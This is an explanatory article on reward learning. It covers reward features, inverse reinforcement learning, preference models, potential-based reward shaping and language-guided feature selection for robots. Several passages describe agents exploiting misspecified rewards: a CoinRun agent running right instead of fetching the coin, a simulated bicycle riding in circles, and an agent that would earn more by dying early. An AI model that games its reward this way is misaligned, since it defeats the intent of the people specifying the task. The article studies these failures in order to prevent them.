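# Using natural language and language models to specify the features a reward depends on

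## Reward features, state abstractions and why words are used to choose them

Reward learning is machine learning that infers what a person wants from their behaviour, choices or words. It produces a reward function, which gives each situation a number that is higher the more the situation would please the person. A robot can search for the behaviour that earns the most reward, and a developer can train a chatbot to give answers that score well. Before the learning starts, someone has to decide which features of a situation the reward can depend on. For a robot that fetches coffee, these could include the length of its route, the tilt of the cup, and its distance from the table, the laptop, the fruit bowl or the owner. The owner cares a great deal about one or two of these features and is indifferent to most of them, but the request "bring me a coffee" doesn't mention any.

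One way to choose the features is to have people say what they care about. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can answer questions about a sentence) can then turn their words into a list of things for the robot to measure. But people may leave things out. If the list comes from an instruction, whatever the instruction omits may also be missing from the list and from everything the robot learns afterwards.

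### States, features and weights

A state is the machine's record of the world at one moment. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes each state in a coffee-carrying task with 19 numbers, which give the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, a table, a laptop and a person. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run of the task, from start to finish.

A feature is a measurable aspect of a state, a trajectory or a text that a reward may depend on, such as distance to the laptop or, for a written answer, its number of words. The usual symbol for the list of feature values is φ (phi). A feature weight says how much, and in which direction, a feature changes the reward. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products, and the sum is a linear reward:

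R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For a whole trajectory the rewards of its states add up.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the appeal of this form with highway driving. A driver trades off keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive and could easily list these features, but did not believe they could write down the weights. Their algorithm therefore takes the features as known and works from an expert's driving. Inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In a footnote, they add that a reward such as "personal happiness" may be easy to state in English but very hard to write as a function of states.

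A set of features is also a kind of state abstraction, a simplified description of the state that keeps only what matters for the task. Any two states with the same feature values get the same reward, however different they look to the owner. This is true whether the reward is a linear or nonlinear function of the features.

### From behaviour to weights

People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a model of how a reward turns into behaviour. The standard one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

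P(τ) = exp R(τ) / (sum of exp R over all possible trajectories)

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory. The probability that a person produces a trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average feature values in the demonstrations. This one is used because it has the maximum entropy, which means it adds no preference beyond those averages. To fit the weights, the learner compares each feature's average in the demonstrations with the average that its current weights predict, adjusts that feature's weight to reduce the difference, and repeats until the two agree.

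Ziebart and colleagues learned such weights from over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. The learned weights predicted routes that shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' real ones, compared with 72% for a rule based on expected travel time. But the researchers chose the 22 counts, and if a driver avoided one street because of the school on it, no weighting of those counts could express that preference.

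Demonstrations take effort, and a good deal of reward learning uses choices instead: a person looks at two trajectories, or two chatbot answers, and picks the better. For this case Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, like most of the field, use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

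The probability of choosing B is the exponential of B's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both options' rewards. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so equal rewards make the two choices equally likely. This is the maximum-entropy formula with two trajectories in the sum. Preference models, which predict which of two options a person will prefer, often use this formula.

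### Coffee and a laptop

Suppose the robot can carry a full cup along either of two paths. Path A is direct, with length 1.0, but passes almost over the laptop, with a closeness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Path B goes around the laptop, with length 1.4 and closeness 0.1. The owner's true reward is minus length minus 2 times closeness, so A scores −1.0 − 1.8 = −2.8 and B scores −1.4 − 0.2 = −1.6. B scores 1.2 higher, so by either formula the owner picks B about 77% of the time.

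Suppose a learner's only feature is length. B is the longer path, so the learner can explain the owner's choice only by giving length a positive weight, as if the owner liked long routes. A weight of 3 reproduces the 77% exactly, so the learned reward looks correct on this table. On a table with no laptop, where the robot can go straight (length 1.0) or loop round (length 2.0), the learned reward is 6 for the loop and 3 for the straight path, but the owner wants the straight path. The error is worse when the laptop is there and a route of length 1.8 runs right past it at closeness 0.9. That route's true reward is −3.6, lower than that of either original path, but the learned reward ranks it above both.

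This scenario is common in the literature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) start with a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop, has no feature for laptops, and gets a push from the person beside it. They multiply the reward inside the exponential by a number β (beta), which measures how well the known features can explain what the person did. When the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature. In the coffee example, this would happen if the robot assumed that shorter routes are better, because the choice of B would then look no better than random. It would not happen if the weight on length were free, because a preference for long routes would explain B.

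Adding closeness to the feature set fixes the omission but does not determine the weights. If *a* is the weight on length and *b* is the weight on closeness, B beats A whenever *a* is greater than 2*b*, which covers half of all possible pairs of weights. Even if the owner repeated the choice a thousand times and the learner had the exact 77% figure, it could infer only that *a* − 2*b* = 3. The true pair (−1, −2) satisfies this equation, but so do (0, −1.5), which describes an owner who does not mind how far the robot goes, and (3, 0), which again describes an owner who likes long routes.

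In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call this degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues point out that one of these functions sets every weight to zero, which makes all trajectories equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, and show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can help. In the coffee example, a table with no laptop is such an environment. If the owner again chooses between lengths 1.0 and 1.4 there, many times, they will take the longer path about 40% of the time. That fixes *a* at −1, and *b* at −2 follows.

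### Learning the features too

Deep IRL gives a neural network every number in the state and lets it learn the features and how to combine them at the same time, so no designer has to foresee what matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) explains that this goes wrong with little data because a more flexible function can fit the same demonstrations in more ways. Someone who steers the cup round the laptop once may also have kept it upright and moved it in a curve, so a reward for upright cups or for curved motion fits that demonstration as well as a reward for avoiding the laptop. Keeping the cup upright and moving it in a curve are then spurious correlations, which predict the person's choices in the training data but are not the reason for them.

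*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a learner trained on the raw state with one given a few features proposed by a language model. For the simulated robot arm, the raw state was 97 numbers at each of 21 moments. After the researchers moved the goal, the raw-state learner scored 0.40 at keeping the cup away from the laptop, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best. A random trajectory scored 0.37. Across all seven simulated tasks, the raw-state learner stayed within 0.1 of random, so it had learned next to nothing that carried over. The learner with language-model features scored 0.90 on the laptop task. The averages come from only three random seeds, but the gap between the two learners is wide.

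More data does not always fix this. Tien and colleagues trained preference models on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, with all the relevant information included in the state. In one task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. The model predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, yet a robot trained on its reward succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The model had learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. In nearly every training run, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree. They differ behind the head, where the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved further back. A high score on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right features if those comparisons come from the same narrow range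 of situations as the training data.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the general term "causal confusion" for models that come to depend on spurious correlations. It cites an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can learn the goal of running to the right instead of getting the coin.

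### Three ways to get the features wrong

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) sorts the possible faults of a feature set into three kinds and pairs each with an edit: adding a feature, masking one out, or generalising one.

A feature set can omit something relevant, as the length-only learner's did above. Peng and colleagues call such a set under-specified, and the term also fits an instruction or a demonstration that leaves out something the true reward depends on. More demonstrations cannot fill the gap, because the learner has no way to represent the missing feature. Abbeel and Ng proved a limit on the damage. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by some residual, the learner's performance falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to the residual's largest value. This is reassuring when the omission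 is minor, but in the coffee example the missing term can reach 2, which is more than the whole cost of path B. The guarantee also applies only to the environment of the demonstrations, not to a new kitchen.

A feature set can also include something irrelevant. Suppose a wooden bowl stands near the laptop, so that path A has a closeness to the bowl of 0.8 and path B of 0.2. A reward consisting only of minus 2 times closeness to the bowl puts B ahead by 1.2, exactly the true margin. The mistake shows only when someone moves the bowl. In theory, an extra feature does little harm, and Ziebart and colleagues give a bound on the error in the estimated feature averages that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But accurate averages do not help much when two features rise and fall together, since either could receive the weight. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a simulated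 arm has to reach a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to it and the effort spent. When the inputs also included joint angles and speeds, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Performance fell almost linearly as the number of such distractors increased. Including an irrelevant feature is still the less serious fault, at least in principle, because varied enough data can drive its weight to zero.

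The remaining fault is that a feature can be too narrow or too broad. "Distance to the laptop" is too narrow if the owner is worried about electronics in general, and the robot will carry a cup straight over a phone. "Distance to any object" is too broad and would keep the robot away from the coaster where the cup belongs. This fault is easy to miss because such a feature can fit every demonstration until a new object appears.

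### What words can and cannot carry

A person can often fix any of these faults with one sentence. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the laptop and implies a reason, so a listener can infer that the phone matters too and the bowl doesn't. Conveying the same information by demonstration would take several carefully arranged tables. Hwang and colleagues write that demonstrations show how to act, while language specifies what is important. In language-guided abstraction, a language model uses the instruction to identify the relevant parts of the state. It can output a relevance mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which parts matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop.

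In the coffee example, that mask omits length because the instruction does not mention it. A learner with closeness as its only feature reproduces the owner's 77% with a weight of −1.5 and no longer has the absurd preference for long routes, but it also has no reason to keep a route short. It rates a path of length 5.0 that never comes near the laptop above B, although that path's true reward is −5.0 and B's is −1.6. The owner presumably thought it too obvious to say that coffee should arrive by a reasonably direct route.

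Words can also be vague about the feature itself. Hwang and colleagues give the example of "Stay away", which could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. Even a clear phrase needs grounding, the step that links it to states, objects or feature values. In their 2020 experiments, Bobu and colleagues measured distance to the laptop only in the horizontal plane, because coffee falls and a cup held high above a keyboard is no safer than one held low. They measured it out to 0.3 metres. The phrase "away from the laptop" specifies neither the plane nor the 0.3-metre limit.

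Language is worst at conveying exact quantities. Peng and colleagues note that users may find it hard to describe the right height for pouring water into a plant pot, and the same is true of the tilt of a cup or the speed at which a passenger likes to take a bend. Asking for numbers does not help much. Bobu and colleagues did not ask for them because, they note, people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences precisely. In Peng and colleagues' plant-watering task, the height comes from the demonstration, and the relevant feature is how far the robot's hand is from the height at which the person watered. Some sentences name a feature and also indicate how much weight it should have. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" asks for a larger weight on the feature it names, but the editing method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*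 uses only the feature.

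## Turning instructions into rewards before large language models

Researchers were turning instructions into rewards well before large language models existed. Their systems had no general knowledge of English. Each one got its word meanings from a dictionary that its designers wrote, or from examples that paired sentences with behaviour in one setting. None could infer that someone who asks for coffee also doesn't want it spilled on their laptop. How much this limitation mattered depended on whether the instruction supplied the whole reward or only added a hint to an existing one.

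### Commands as goals

In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) translated commands into reward functions rather than sequences of actions, because a sequence often fits only one situation. For example, "Go to the green room" might become three steps north and two east, which fails if the robot starts somewhere else. Given a reward function, the robot could work out the steps itself, so the same command worked in new environments and even on a robot with a different set of actions. The system learned what words meant from demonstrations of commands, as in the earlier *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014).

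*A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017) uses the same kind of small simulated world, with coloured rooms and movable objects. It explicitly assumes that the designers know every possible reward function in advance, so the learner only has to pick one. This limits the approach, because an instruction can't bring in a feature that the designers didn't think of.

In 2018, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, loosened this restriction by building rewards out of parts. Their parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, turns a command into a logical expression. For going to a red chair, the expression is:

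near(the(λx.agent(x)), the(λy.red(y) ∧ chair(y)))

The symbol λ (lambda) introduces a placeholder, ∧ means "and", and "the" picks out the object that fits the description. The expression is true when the robot is near the red chair. The reward is 1 in states where the expression is true and 0 in all others, so it depends on a single binary feature. The designers still had to program each basic test, such as "red", "near" or "in", but the parser could combine the tests in ways they had not listed.

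To train the parser, Williams and colleagues showed online workers pictures from before and after a task and asked for a command that would produce the change. A candidate expression passed if it was false in every "before" state and true in every "after" state. This check is quick because it doesn't require computing how the robot would behave. On 50 training commands, learning took 87 seconds, compared with about 13 hours for a version that planned the robot's behaviour 20 steps ahead.

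Some wrong meanings also pass the check. Suppose the command is "go near the block" and the robot in the example ends up near the block and inside the blue room. The expression for "in the blue room" then passes too. To address such spurious correlations, the researchers showed each command carried out in several different layouts. With three pairs of states per command, the parser reached an F1 score of 0.82 on commands it had not seen, compared with 0.75 for two pairs and 0.71 for one. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the parser's answers that are right with the share of all commands that it gets right.) The researchers had removed 174 faulty commands by hand before obtaining these scores. With those commands left in, the score was 0.64.

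A correct expression could still produce the wrong behaviour. When someone asked a real robot to "get to the right of the block", Williams and colleagues expected it to drive around the block. Instead, the planner chose a more efficient solution, pushing the block aside until the robot was on its right. The parser had interpreted the sentence correctly but lacked the assumption that a landmark stays where it is, which the speaker had no reason to mention. A person would need to add "without moving the block", and would probably think of this only after watching the robot move it.

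Rewards of this kind also depend only on the final state. Williams and colleagues give "walk carefully along the river" as a command that no goal state can express. The coffee robot has the same problem. If its reward is 1 when the cup is on the desk, a route over the laptop earns the same reward as a route around it.

### Features from a game manual

S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay, in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), wrote a program that plays the strategy game Civilization II with the help of its official manual. Most of the manual's 2,083 sentences have no bearing on a given position, so the program looks for the most relevant one and derives features from it. It uses these features in its action-value function, which estimates how well the game will turn out if the program makes a given move.

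The program learned which sentences were useful without being told, from the results of simulated games, while it learned to play. It ran 500 simulations at each step. This works for a computer game, where simulations take little compute, but a robot in a kitchen can't try out 500 versions of the next minute.

Here the manual's words select features but do not define the program's goal, which is still to win the game. If the manual leaves out an important tactic, the program loses a hint, but it can still learn from simulated games that the tactic works if it happens to try it. The command parsers could not make up for missing information this way, because the sentence was their only source for the goal.

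### Learning to recognise success

Logical expressions require someone to program the basic tests. A neural network can instead learn from examples to classify whether a state satisfies an instruction, and its output can serve as the reward. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that does this, called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples).

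AGILE trains two networks together, a policy and a reward model. The policy chooses an action in each state given the instruction, and the reward model judges whether a state matches an instruction. The reward model's positive examples come from a fixed collection of instructions paired with states that satisfy them. Its negative examples are states the policy has just reached, paired with the instruction it was trying to follow. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward.

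This becomes a problem once the policy gets good, because some of its states do satisfy the instruction and the reward model should not learn to reject them. AGILE therefore leaves out the states that the reward model rates highest and uses the remaining ρ (rho) per cent as negatives. Real successes are labelled as failures if ρ is too large, while too small a value excludes the near-misses that would teach the reward model the most.

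A reward model of this kind could, in principle, learn what an instruction leaves out. If every example state for "bring me a coffee" shows a dry laptop, and the policy starts producing states with coffee on the keyboard, the reward model would learn from the contrast that a wet laptop is a failure. But it could just as easily learn that the tablecloth must be a certain colour, if all the examples happened to share one, because the examples reflect both the unstated preference and accidents of how someone collected them.

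Demonstrations give more information because they show the whole route. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) applied inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations paired with commands. Their reward function is a neural network that receives both the command and what the agent sees, so one network works for many commands. They argue that such a reward carries over to new environments better than a policy learned directly from the same commands. This is plausible because the route to the kitchen differs from house to house, while a kitchen remains recognisable. In their experiments with realistic visual environments, the learned rewards transferred to new tasks and new environments, while the directly learned policies performed poorly.

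Fu and colleagues' method requires knowing how the environment responds to every action in order to compute the behaviour that the current reward predicts. This knowledge is available in a simulator but not in most homes. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, proposed an adversarial version in which the reward is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own attempts, broadly as in AGILE. They also generated extra instructions for existing trajectories to train the reward on a wider variety of goals. Their method beat several earlier ones by a large margin on a set of navigation instructions.

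### Adding hints without changing the goal

A sentence can also help when the true reward is available but too rare to learn from. If an agent earns a point only when it finishes a task, every attempt looks equally bad until it finishes once by luck. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016) describes an example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for riding towards a goal, without penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

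Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back together give −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than an agent that goes to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which would normally be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then adds the reward:

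F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each position and γ is 1, a step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. The shuffle then lowers the total reward by 2, as it did without shaping.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its total shaping reward is:

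[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every state in the middle, which leaves:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as *T* grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. This holds even if the potential is misleading, though a misleading potential can slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward for moving between states may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

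Tasks that end need one more condition. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before it, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end.

### LEARN

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) used a sentence to define a potential function for reward shaping. Their system, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), helps an agent play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character moves through a series of rooms, climbing ladders and ropes, collecting keys and dodging skulls.

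Goyal and colleagues began with 20 recordings of people playing the game, about 183,000 frames, and cut out 2,708 three-second clips. For each clip, three online workers wrote what they would tell a friend who wanted to play that way. Goyal and colleagues threw out sets of answers that contained generic remarks such as "Good game!" and kept 6,870 descriptions, one of which is just "wait". They didn't correct the spelling, so the data also include "ladder dwon and running this away".

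The next step was to train a classifier to tell whether a stretch of play matches a sentence. The classifier receives the sentence and 18 numbers, one for each action the player can take, but no images of the screen. Each number is the share of time spent on that action, so a stretch of play that was half "left" and half "down" has 0.5 for those two actions and 0 for the others. Positive examples pair a stretch of play with its own description. Negative examples pair it with a description drawn at random from the others, or pair a real description with a made-up mixture of actions. The classifier learned from 160,000 such pairs to output the probability that the actions and the sentence are related (p_R) and the probability that they are unrelated (p_U).

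During play, LEARN takes the mixture of all the actions so far in the episode, written f_t, and compares it with the instruction. The potential is the difference between the two probabilities, and the shaping reward follows Ng and colleagues' formula:

φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t)

R_lang = γφ(f_t) − φ(f_(t−1))

The potential lies between −1 and 1. For example, the instruction might be "Jump over the skull while going to the left", and the agent's latest moves might raise the potential from 0.2 to 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the agent then earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295. LEARN multiplies this by a constant λ and adds it to the game's own reward.

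Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks in which the agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and the only other reward was 1 point for arriving. Workers wrote three descriptions of each task, and the researchers trained agents ten times with each description. After 500,000 time steps, agents with language rewards had completed the task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without them. This is a 69% increase, although Goyal and colleagues report 60%. Agents with language rewards learned significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks and significantly slower on one. One description of the slower task was "Jump once then down", and LEARN's rewards matched it poorly. The game has separate actions for jumping, jumping left and jumping right, but people use the same word for all three.

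In another task, the agent had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. Two of the workers who described it mentioned the ladder, but the third wrote only "move to the left and go under the skulls". With the first two descriptions, LEARN's reward rose slightly when the agent pressed "down" more often (correlations of 0.16 and 0.36). With the third, the correlation was −0.63, so LEARN was discouraging an action that the task required. This happened because the classifier uses the share of time the agent spends on each action, and time spent on an action that the description doesn't mention makes the match look worse. That helps with "climb down the ladder", where every action except "down" wastes time, but not when the description omits a necessary action.

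The first two descriptions sped up learning significantly, and the third, which gave bad advice, made no significant difference. One task is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect from the shaping theorem, because the agent still got its point only at the bottom of the ladder.

### Whether the theorem covers LEARN

LEARN's reward has the form the theorem requires, which is the discounted new potential minus the old one. But the theorem is about potentials that depend only on the state, while LEARN's depends on the agent's past actions, which the game's state does not record. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues solve this by adding a count of each past action to the state. The potential then depends only on the state, and a policy that was best in the original game is still best in the enlarged one. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*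 (2021) gives a similar proof for potentials that depend on the whole history of states.

This works because the counts cover only actions that the agent has already taken. But *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if a potential depends on the action the agent is about to choose, it shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to correct for the shift each time it chooses.

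The appendix does not require the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, so the term γ^T φ(f_T) stays in the total reward, and its effect could be large. Suppose γ is 0.99 and λ is 1, and leave aside the starting potential, which is the same for every run. An agent that matches the sentence well (φ = 0.9) and reaches the goal at step 100 collects about 0.70. An agent that matches the sentence equally well but dies at step 20 collects about 0.74, so dying early would earn more than reaching the goal.

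LEARN therefore satisfies the theorem's condition on form, but it satisfies the condition on endings only if the software resets the potential to zero when an episode ends. The experiments show no sign of serious harm, since the final policies were significantly better on 8 of the 15 tasks and not significantly different on the other 7. The reset also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the only reward is for reaching the goal, zero potentials at the end give the same total reward to every run that misses it, however close the run came. That paper deliberately gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

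### From joystick actions to camera images

LEARN takes only the agent's actions into account, so it cannot use an instruction such as "avoid the skulls". *PixL2R: Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Natural Language by Mapping Pixels to Rewards* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) presented its successor, PixL2R, which compares the instruction with video from three cameras. The agent is a simulated robot arm with tasks such as pressing a button, turning a tap or closing a window, often with other objects on the table.

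PixL2R was trained on 1,300 videos (100 for each of 13 tasks) and 520 descriptions. It learned to give a complete video a score of 1 if it matched the description and −1 if it didn't, with scores closer to 0 for shorter pieces of a video. When there were several objects on the table, the mismatched descriptions were of a task with an object the arm wasn't using. Otherwise the network could have succeeded by checking only whether the described object was on the table, not whether the arm was using it.

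Goyal and colleagues evaluated the language rewards on 16 of their 39 test scenes, the ones where a detailed hand-written reward had done significantly better than a simple reward for success. Adding language to the hand-written reward raised the average number of successes from 79 to 127. This suggests that the hand-written rewards were far from perfect, although the comparison left out the other 23 scenes, which were either too easy or too hard to show a difference.

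The system may have used little of the language. When the researchers replaced the part that reads the words in order with a simple average of the words, the system succeeded 138 times, so word order made no measurable difference. The sentence works as a label, because "green" and "button" are enough to identify the right task in a set of 13.

The workers' sentences also described almost nothing except the object the arm was handling. This made data collection easier, since a description of one scene could be reused for any of the 100 scenes with the same task. But the data therefore contained almost nothing about how to treat the other objects, so a network trained on it had little chance to learn that people would rather the arm didn't knock over the coffee machine on its way to the button.

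### What limited these methods and what lasted

All of these systems needed examples from the setting in which they would work. LEARN's 6,870 descriptions are all about one video game, so they would not help a robot in a kitchen. PixL2R's descriptions contain 264 different words. Williams and colleagues could teach their parser with only six sentences. It could then handle "go to the blue room", which was not one of the six, but only because they had put "blue" in its starting dictionary. Ready-made representations of words helped a little. Goyal and colleagues tried two of them in LEARN so that words with similar meanings would start out close together. Such representations can encode that "hop" resembles "jump", but a system needs far more than that to work out that coffee damages laptops.

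More data of the same kind would have widened the vocabulary but done little to help systems infer what instructions leave out. A description of what someone did in a clip rarely mentions what they took care not to do, so a system that learns only to match descriptions with behaviour has little evidence of it. Goal states and demonstrations can show some of what the words omit, but without background knowledge the learner cannot tell whether something it observes was a deliberate precaution or happened by chance.

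Later work kept the idea of translating words into a reward and leaving the actions to a planner or a learner. Language models that write reward functions as code are still used this way. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extends LEARN to match whole trajectories with instructions and reports more completed tasks, on average, on 15 tasks from the same game.

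Potentials are also still used. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on both images and text to help construct the potential, and keeps improving it during training. The environment's own reward still defines success. By Ng and colleagues' result, a mistake or omission by the model therefore slows learning without changing the goal, provided that the potential is zero where episodes end.

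That protection disappears when no other reward exists. In *Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning*, Goyal, Mooney and Niekum (2023) give an agent a demonstration of one task and a sentence about how the new task differs, such as "Go to the opposite side of the wide table". Their system predicts the new goal, and the agent's only reward is the potential difference φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is minus the distance to that goal. Summed along a route without discounting, this reward equals the distance to the goal at the start minus the distance at the end. Two routes with the same start and end therefore earn the same total, even if the agent breaks a vase on one of them.

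## Selecting the relevant features from an instruction

A large language model has the general knowledge that the systems in the previous section lacked. For example, it can classify an orange as a fruit without any training in the robot's setting. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to give the model an instruction and a list of everything the robot can perceive, and ask which items matter. The model only has to choose features from the list, not invent them.

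### Language-guided abstraction

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as language-guided abstraction (LGA). Its robots learn by behavioural cloning instead of inferring a reward. A person demonstrates a task a few times, and the robot learns a policy that reproduces the person's action in each state. As in reward learning, the same demonstration can fit several tasks. After one demonstration with an orange, the task could be to pick up any object, to pick up an orange or to hand an orange to the user.

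LGA deals with this in three steps. First, software outlines and names the objects in the camera image, producing a text list such as "orange, brush, drill" with a position for each item. A language model then uses the instruction to select the relevant items from the list. For "bring me a fruit", it would keep the orange and drop the brush and the drill. Finally, LGA turns the selection back into an image, with ones at the pixels of the relevant objects and zeros everywhere else.

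The policy trains on these masked images and never receives the instruction. An apple and an orange look much alike to it, since each is a patch of ones on a background of zeros. A policy that has learned to fetch the patch can therefore fetch a fruit it has never seen, as long as the language model recognises it as a fruit.

Peng and colleagues tested LGA in VIMA, a simulated tabletop with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. They gave the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 the command and one candidate at a time, such as the object type "bowl", and asked whether the target object could be of that type. GPT-4 reasoned step by step, then answered "yes" or "no". Covering every type, colour and texture takes 110 questions per command.

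### How well LGA worked

The tests covered 13 scenarios. In nine, the robot had to pick up an object and put it on a pallet, with commands ranging from "Bring me the red heart" to "Bring me a consonant with a warm color on it". Two involved rotating an object, and two involved sweeping a block without touching something else on the table.

Peng and colleagues judged each list by how well the resulting policy performed. They drew training tasks from the list, had an automated expert demonstrate them, and tested the policy on 20 new scenes drawn from a "true" list. A list that is too short gives the policy no practice with some of the test objects, while one that is too long means some demonstrations cover objects that never appear in the test.

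With 10 to 50 demonstrations, LGA policies succeeded more often than policies trained by behavioural cloning on the original images. They also beat a version of cloning that received the outlines of all the objects as well as the image, so the advantage came at least partly from telling the robot which objects mattered.

Eighteen participants also made lists for the same commands, once from scratch and once by correcting GPT-4's answers. Both kinds of list led to policies about as good as LGA's, but correcting took significantly less time (p < 0.001 on every task). Some of the time saved was probably due to the format, because participants had to type or paste their selections into a file. A command such as "Bring me the heart", which allows any texture, required them to list all 81 textures, so a button for "any texture" would have narrowed the gap.

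Two further experiments changed the scene after training. In the first, the policy trained on 50 demonstrations with, for example, red and blue objects, and was then tested with pink ones or an extra object on the table. LGA policies performed better than cloned policies, even those trained on demonstrations with added noise to make them more robust. In the second, training scenes contained either a tomato or an apple, while test scenes contained both. The robot received commands it had seen, such as "Bring me a tomato", and one it hadn't, "Bring me a fruit". LGA again performed better, because GPT-4 could interpret the new command and give the policy the same kind of mask as before.

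In all of these experiments, the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects, so the results measure how well GPT-4 selects from a correct list, not how well the whole method works with a camera. Peng and colleagues also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using ordinary software to outline and name what its front camera saw. After one demonstration of each task, Spot could bring a fruit to a person and throw away a drink, even with different objects and with distractors on the table. Peng and colleagues describe the results as consistent but give no success rate. Most failures happened because the software outlined an object but failed to name it, so the object was missing from the list the language model selects from.

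### Checking the "true" lists

Three of the researchers defined the "true" lists, and comparing these with GPT-4's answers shows mistakes in both. For "something to drink water out of", the researchers accepted a bowl, a container and a pan. GPT-4 left out the pan, as most people probably would. For the consonant with a warm colour, GPT-4 included the letter T and the researchers did not, although T is a consonant and was among the available objects. For "Rotate something to drink water out of", the researchers' list allows only four textures, all red. The list for the red heart has the same four, so this looks like a copying error.

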